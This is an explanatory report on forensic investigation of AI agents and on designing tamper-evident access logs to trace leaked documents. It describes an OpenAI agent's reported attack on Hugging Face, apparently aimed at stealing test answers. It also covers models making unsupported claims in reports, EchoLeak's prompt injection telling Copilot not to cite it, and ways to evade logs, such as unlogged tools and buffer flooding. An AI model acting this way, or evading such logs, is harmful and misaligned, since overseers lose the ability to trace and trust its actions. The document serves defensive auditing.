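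GLM-5.2 did better when ordinary software made it keep a running list of steps, each linked to evidence, and checked the list for gaps. On 12 cases, correct ordering was 94%, compared with 76% for a version that could only search, and the share of evidence found but not used was 5%, compared with 31%. Giving the model more turns to investigate did not reliably help.

Reports written by models have a similar weakness. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models write up evidence from two phones. For one phone, all three models included all 27 required facts, but only 168 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 189 required citations were valid, and none of Llama 3.1 8B's 135 were. For the other phone, the researchers' rules allowed no findings at all, yet the models made 48 factual claims, 38 of them unsupported. This second test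 was deliberately extreme and used only one report per model, but it suggests that models may make unsupported claims in any investigation where an accurate report would be almost empty.

### Dividing the work

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the July attack by OpenAI's agents from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the logs for containing real attack commands, according to its account quoted by The Stack. It switched to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Other organisations would benefit from checking before an incident whether their chosen model will process such logs.

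Some of the work should go to ordinary programs, because the answer is a matter of matching or sorting:

- searching for an exact value, such as an account number or a canary
- putting events in time order
- looking up which record a label refers to
- checking that every record cited in a draft report exists and contains the value attributed to it
- comparing the agent's transcript with other logs.

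*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, notes that a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the session transcript may mean that someone has edited the transcript. It also notes that when one agent hands work to another, the second agent's transcript can label the instruction as the user's. To find out whether a value came from the user, an investigator therefore has to trace the instruction back to the session that created it.

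A model is more useful where the wording varies or nobody knows what to look for. It could search thousands of answers for a paraphrase of the factory memo, explain an unfamiliar command, or suggest which twenty actions to examine first. Investigators should treat each result as a lead and require a record identifier with it, so that a program can confirm the record exists and a person can judge whether it supports the claim. Because the model will be reading text that the attacker wrote, it should have no tools that could alter evidence or send it elsewhere. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) examines this risk.

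*SIR-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that respond to security incidents. Models that grade such work may accept a restated alert as an investigation, so the benchmark's grader credits an agent with investigating only when there is concrete evidence that it did. The same rule is useful for reviewing what a model reports.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* advises establishing what an agent did, and when, before asking why. Hugging Face separated actions from motive in the reconstruction quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. It counted about 17,600 actions recovered from logs of a code sandbox the agent had used, but introduced its theory that the agent wanted to steal test answers with "we believe".

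Investigators also have to distinguish between three kinds of negative result in a report. "The agent cited no record containing this value" and "the agent left out its citations" are both findings, while "the evidence does not show which record the agent cited" leaves the question open. If an investigator writes only "no source identified", readers can't tell which of the three applies.

Suppose the leaked paragraph from the factory memo turns up in an agent's tool call, the agent cited "in-3", and the company has no binding table. The investigator can report that the agent opened the memo, that the memo contained the paragraph, and that the agent later passed the paragraph to the tool. The investigator should leave unresolved which record the agent cited, even if two models both identify it as the memo. If the provider later supplies the table, the investigator can settle the question and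 name the table as the evidence. If the agent's software never logged the binding as a field, the question will probably stay open.

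## How to build an access log and trace a leaked document with it

A company has to decide before a leak what each access record will hold and which software will write it, because an investigator can't add a missing field to the log afterward.

### What one access record contains

Two published designs cover most of what a record should contain. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes writing a record each time text enters or leaves an agent's context. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes writing one for each action the agent takes. The table combines the two designs to show what would be logged for one reading of the factory memo, using invented values.

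| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 14 May, 10:32:07, read 88,214 | Put the read before or after other events, and notice gaps |
| User | Employee 3307 | Find out whose authority the assistant used |
| Agent | Office assistant, release 5.2 | Tell the assistant's reads from the employee's own |
| Session | 4471 | Find the matching prompts, answers and outbound requests |
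| Item and version | Factory memo, version 4, with its fingerprint | Rule out sessions that read an older text |
| Passages placed in context | Passages 3 and 9, with their fingerprints | Rule out sessions that never received the leaked words |
| Permission used | Member of the site-planning group | Find out why the system allowed the read |
| Later tool calls | Calls 12 and 13 | Check what the agent sent out after reading |

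A fingerprint of the exact text identifies the version of a file. The file name and the time are not enough, even together, because people edit files and a search index can keep supplying the old text for a while after an edit.

The software can't fill in the last field when it writes the access record because the tool calls haven't happened yet, so each tool call's record should list the access records for everything in the context window at the time. An investigator can follow those links back from a suspicious request to the memo, or forward from the memo to every request that came after it.

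When an agent saves a note or summarizes a long conversation, the log should also record which passages went into it. Then, if a session the following week loads a note about the factory closure, a search for the memo will find that session as well. Shah and Kathrotia add that the company must keep the original conversation for as long as the note exists, or investigators won't be able to trace the note back to its source.

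Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one security check in a simulated incident. A keyword search of a plain text log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the right field returned just that one. They designed both the incident and the searches, so the difference might be smaller on a real log.

### Writing the record before releasing the text

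The retrieval layer is the software that finds passages and passes them to the model. It should write the access record, in this order:

1. The retrieval layer receives a request and gives it the next sequence number.
2. It checks the user's permissions and selects the passages.
3. It sends the record to the log and waits for confirmation.
4. It releases the passages to the model.

If the software fails between steps 3 and 4, the log shows a read that never happened. This is a minor problem, and adding a short second record to confirm each release would expose it, because the false entry would have no confirmation. If the layer instead released the text before writing the log record, a failure between the two steps would leave the model with the memo and the log with no record of the read.

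The model should not write the access log. It can be wrong about what it read, and an attacker who controls its instructions can tell it to leave something out. Its citations are unreliable for the same reasons, because they list only what the model mentioned. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to cite it, and Copilot's audit log omitted files when a user asked for a summary without a link.

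The agent's harness can write the record instead. The harness is the ordinary program that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. An attacker can't use prompts to make it write false entries, but it can still leave things out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected them, requested a single call, and saved neither the model's message nor its own rejection. It dropped messages, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs, and each record still looked complete.

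A retrieval layer that runs separately from the harness avoids this problem if the agent can't reach the files any other way, so the document store should accept requests only from the retrieval layer. If the agent also has a general file-reading tool with its own password, it can read the memo without leaving an access record.

### Linking the records with hashes

Someone with control of the log could still delete a record later. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash is a fingerprint of the kind described earlier. The log computes a hash for each record from that record and the hash before it:

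h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first record's hash uses an agreed starting value, h_0. Each hash depends on its own record and all earlier ones.

Suppose an administrator deletes record 500 to protect a colleague. An auditor who recomputes the chain will get a different value from that point on. But a careful administrator would also recompute every later hash, making the altered log consistent with itself. To catch this, the company must regularly send the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't alter it, such as write-once storage or another organisation. The recomputed chain won't match the hash stored there.

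Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 events, first alone and then with hashes stored outside the log. The chain alone detected an edited or deleted record in nine of ten positions. It missed the last record because no later hash depended on it. It never detected a fork, in which someone writes a second, consistent history from some point onwards. Comparing the log with the outside hashes detected every change and every fork.

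Records written since the last outside copy remain unprotected. If the log sends a hash every ten minutes, an intruder has up to ten minutes to rewrite the newest entries. The chain also shows only that someone changed the log, so the company needs a second copy of the log to recover the deleted record.

### Missing and false records

A hash chain protects only the records that reach it. The chain is still valid if the assistant reads the memo and nothing writes a record, or if a record is false from the start. Dai and colleagues made a harness write 28 false records, half of which left out the model's reply and half of which included an invented sentence. All 28 passed the harness's own hash-chain verification.

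*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) says that tamper-evident logging "proves integrity, never completeness". It proposes recording events at points an agent can't avoid, such as calls to the model or to a tool, and numbering the entries at each point. A lost entry then leaves a gap in the numbers, which can raise an alarm when the next entry arrives. This works only if the software assigns the number before the entry can be lost. If the log assigns numbers as it stores records, a read that never reaches the log leaves no gap.

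The HANSARD paper also proposes that, before the system starts, a company sign a list of the channels it records and those it knows it doesn't. An investigator could then distinguish evidence the company never collected from evidence that has disappeared. The paper describes HANSARD as a design and doesn't report tests of a working system.

To detect false entries, which numbering doesn't catch, an investigator needs a second record from software that the writer of the first doesn't control. Dai and colleagues placed one program between the harness and the model to copy every message, and used another to log each process started and each file changed. They compared the ledger these programs produced with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered.

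On 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, this method found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. In an earlier set, the rules first flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, and the researchers reduced that to one by adding exceptions after seeing the false alarms. A company will probably need to make similar adjustments for its own software.

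The same comparison can check an access log. If the company copies every prompt sent to the model, a program can search those copies for known passages of the memo. If a prompt contains passage 9 but the log doesn't show that session reading it, the log missed an access. The model's provider may also keep its own copy, which neither the company's administrators nor an intruder can alter. In the same 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. Customers with zero data retention can't use this second check because the provider doesn't keep copies of their prompts.

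### Three logging systems and what they cost

Researchers have built and measured several tamper-evident logs for agents. Each of the three below shows how much overhead an access log might add, though none is purely an access log.

Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, which intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The signature lets an outsider verify who produced the record. Aegis delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and delayed 99% of them by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Most of the paper's evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, none of which they have used in a complete investigation.

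The Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. These figures come mainly from simulated activity on one computer and exclude the time to send data over a network. Every 100 events, the system prepares a hash for publication on a public blockchain, which the operator can't rewrite. At the prices the researchers assumed, publication would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The expense makes sense when two organisations distrust each other and have no outside party they both accept. For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient.

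*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs a whole agent run into one sealed file, averaging 76 kilobytes. The average slowdown was 3.2%, too small to measure reliably, with uncertainty ranging from 10.5% faster to 16.9% slower. A follow-up on another machine found a fixed delay of about 4.6 seconds per process, which hardly matters in a ten-minute run but would nearly double a five-second one.

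| System | When it writes | Measured cost | Main gap for an access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (Nian and colleagues) | Before the tool call runs | 8.3 ms per call | Names the immediate caller, but not always the agent or person who delegated the task |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | As events reach the recorder | 48 µs and 512 bytes per event | Does not try to guarantee that every event reaches it |
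| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | During the run, sealing the file afterwards | 76 KB per run, with no clear slowdown | Drops events rather than delay the agent |

The delays are not directly comparable, because the Aegis figure includes a network round trip and a check of the company's rules. It is still the best guide to how much delay a retrieval layer would add if it waited for a separate log to confirm each record.

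NovaFabric does the opposite and never makes the agent wait, so it can lose records when the network is busy. That suits a system meant for debugging as well as evidence, but not an access log for confidential files. Its tests also show that logging can fail without raising an error. In an early version, records of network calls, file activity and human approvals were empty in every run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the fault by listing the kinds of record each run should contain and checking for them. After the repair, an average of 65% of the expected kinds were present. The list included kinds that NovaFabric can't yet record, so this doesn't mean that 35% of events were lost.

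In a later test, a NovaFabric server confirmed 41,774 uploads while its index database had no tables. The files survived, but an operator who relied on the confirmations would have believed that a searchable index existed. A retrieval layer that waits for confirmation has the same weakness unless someone regularly looks up a record to check that it is there.

### A constructed investigation

In this invented case, two passages of the factory memo appear word for word on a public website. One contains a sentence that the author added in version 4. The company's access log, which has all the fields described above, lists the memo in 41 assistant sessions. Of these, 17 took place after the author added the sentence, and their records show that they received the new version.

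| Sessions that fit | Number left | What the step rules out | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read any part of the memo | 41 | All other recorded sessions | That every session left a record |
| Read the memo after the author added the sentence | 17 | 24 sessions as the source of that sentence | That both passages came from the same session |
| Received both leaked passages | 6 | 11 sessions as the only source | That two sessions did not leak one passage each |
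| Sent a request to an unapproved host | 2 | None | That either request contained the memo |

The second step is the strongest, because a session can't leak a sentence written after it ended. The 24 earlier sessions could still have leaked the other passage if it was already in the memo, so the investigator should check whether any of those sessions share a user, or an outside email in their context, with one of the 17 later sessions.

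The third step relies on the passage field, because a log that recorded only which memo was retrieved would have left all 17 sessions as possible sources. The step also assumes the simplest explanation, though not the only one, which is that a single session supplied everything on the website.

The investigator can use the fourth step to decide which session to examine first, but not to rule out the other four. In both Copilot attacks, the data left through hosts that Microsoft had approved. An employee could also have copied the answer from the screen, or the company running the model could have leaked the prompt.

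For the two remaining sessions, the investigator checks that the request came after the assistant read the memo. If it did, and the log includes the request's full contents, the investigator can search them for the leaked passages. Finding them would prove that the session sent the memo to that host, though not that the host's owner put it on the website. If the log includes only the destination, the investigator can report that the session received both passages and then contacted an unapproved host. A report drafted by a model may well contain claims that go beyond the log, as Yun and colleagues found, so each statement needs a supporting record.

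Even proof that a session sent the memo would not show that the employee intended it, because the instructions could have come from an email or web page in the prompt.

Nine employees also opened the memo directly, and these steps can't show whether any of them leaked it. The document store's log can show which version each of them opened. Suppose all nine opened version 4. Each then had the whole text and could have photographed the screen without leaving a record. The company is left with 15 possible sources, six sessions and nine direct openings, though one person may account for several of them. Two of the 15 deserve attention first, but the log does not clear the people behind the other 13.

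### If the source left no record

The investigation so far assumes that the log is complete. If the leak came through the assistant and 5% of leaking sessions leave no access record, then before the investigator examines any session, there is a 5% chance that the source is not among the 41 sessions. If an attacker can suppress the record in half of leaking sessions, the chance is 50%.

Finding two suspicious sessions lowers these figures, by an amount that depends on how often innocent sessions look suspicious. Let m be the initial chance that the source left no record. Let a be the chance that the search would turn up at least one suspicious session if the source was in the log, and b the chance that it would do so by coincidence if the source was not. The chance that the source is missing, given that the search found something, is:

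mb / (mb + (1 − m)a)

Suppose a is 80% and b is 20%. If m is 5%, the chance that the source is missing falls to about 1%, and the investigator can reasonably concentrate on the log. If m is 50%, that chance falls only to 20%. The remaining 80% is the chance that the source is any of the 41 recorded sessions, not just one of the two suspicious ones.

A company can estimate how often its log ordinarily misses a read by making test reads and checking the log for each one. If it makes 59 test reads and finds a record of every one, it can be about 95% confident that the log misses fewer than 5% of such reads, because a log that missed 5% would record all 59 only about one time in twenty (0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%).

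A log can record ordinary test reads and still miss someone who is trying to avoid it, as the gap in Copilot's log showed. Shah and Kathrotia list other ways to avoid a log, including steering the agent towards an unlogged tool and sending so many events that the log's buffer overflows. They offer no solution to either problem. The company's testers should try these methods on its own system. If one works, the company should use the higher figure for any leak that could involve a deliberate attacker.

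### A different copy for each reader

A company can also put evidence in the document itself by giving each reader a copy with slightly different wording. A different canary in each copy would work in a similar way, but small changes in wording are harder to spot than a canary such as a strange key in a memo about a factory, which a thief may notice.

The memo's author picks six places where two wordings are equally good, such as "begin" and "start". Each place doubles the number of versions, so six give 64, enough for the 41 sessions and the nine employees who opened the file directly. The retrieval layer chooses an unused version for each session and stores its number in the access record. If the whole memo leaks, the investigator reads off the six choices and looks up the matching session.

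The website in the constructed case quotes only two passages. If they contain three of the six places, the investigator can tell eight groups of versions apart, and about five of the 41 sessions will match the quoted text. More places would help, especially if the author spreads them through the passages most likely to leak. They would also make the trace less vulnerable to changes in the text. When most of the 64 versions are in use, changing one word can turn one reader's copy into another's and cast suspicion on an innocent person.

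A model's paraphrase can erase the differences between copies. An assistant that summarises the memo may write "start" whichever word it received. Two people who compare their copies can also find the differences and mix them. Variations in harmless details, such as giving a cost as £4.2 million or £4.23 million, may survive a paraphrase better, but the author can vary only a limited number of details without misleading anyone.

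Another option is to mark the text the model writes. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly shifts a model's choice of words according to a secret key. In groups of four to six agents, an auditor with the key could attribute between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Because the mark is in the model's own wording, an investigator could use it to identify an answer even if the model had paraphrased the memo. However, telling 41 sessions apart would be much harder, and the tests did not include deliberate attempts to remove the marks.

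Unlike any of the logs described here, distinct copies can identify an employee who photographed the screen, because that employee's version appears in the photograph. But the copies can't show whether the employee leaked the text or had it stolen, and the company has to prepare them before the leak.

### Storage, delay and employee privacy

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping an access log. If each record took 512 bytes, as in the Agent Flight Recorder, a year's log would need about half the space estimated earlier. A second, independent record takes more space. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept needed to be slightly larger than the records it checked, but the version they stored was 2.8 times the size of those records because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. To save space, a company could limit the independent record to sessions that read confidential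 files.

The delay is also small. If answering a question takes 20 reads and each waits 8.3 milliseconds for the log, the user waits an extra sixth of a second. Nian and colleagues put a model's own response time at 1 to 30 seconds.

It is harder to decide what the retrieval layer should do when the log stops working. If it refuses to release text without a record, a fault in the log shuts down the assistant, and an attacker can cause a shutdown by flooding the log. If it releases the text anyway, an attacker who floods the log can read files without being recorded. A sensible compromise is to refuse confidential files, allow ordinary ones, and note in the log when recording stopped. During an hour-long outage, employees would lose access to the factory memo but could still look up the holiday policy.

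The most serious drawback of a complete log is the loss of privacy. It can show that an employee read about sick pay, then grievance procedures, then notice periods. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, but do not offer a worked-out solution.

Some technical measures help. Shah and Kathrotia suggest mixing a secret key into the fingerprints, as described earlier for tool calls. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each record with a separate key, so in the constructed case the company could unlock the records of the six sessions that received both passages and leave the rest encrypted. But each of those keys is derived from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read every record in the batch.

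Deletion also needs planning, because removing a record breaks the hash chain. The Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by chaining only short entries, each containing a fingerprint of the record's contents, and storing the encrypted contents elsewhere. Destroying the key makes the contents unreadable and leaves the chain intact. The short entry still shows the time and the name of the tool, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this approach satisfies the GDPR. The retention rules discussed earlier still require the company to set a date for deleting the entries themselves.

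Software that removes secrets from a log can also damage the log. In one test, NovaFabric's scanner removed all 14 kinds of planted password and key, but it also destroyed three of nine harmless values, including a file fingerprint and a run identifier, because they looked like keys. Access records consist largely of such values, and without them an investigator can't link a session to a version of the memo. Seyedkazemi Ardebili corrected the scanner's rules, but it no longer recognises one older type of key.

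Rules about who may use the log matter at least as much as these measures. The company can require a second person to approve each search, keep a record of the reason for it, and forbid managers from using the log to judge how hard people work. It should also tell employees that it records what the assistant reads for them and, if it marks each person's copy of a document, that it does so. An employee who knows this could paraphrase a document before leaking it, but others may decide not to leak at all.
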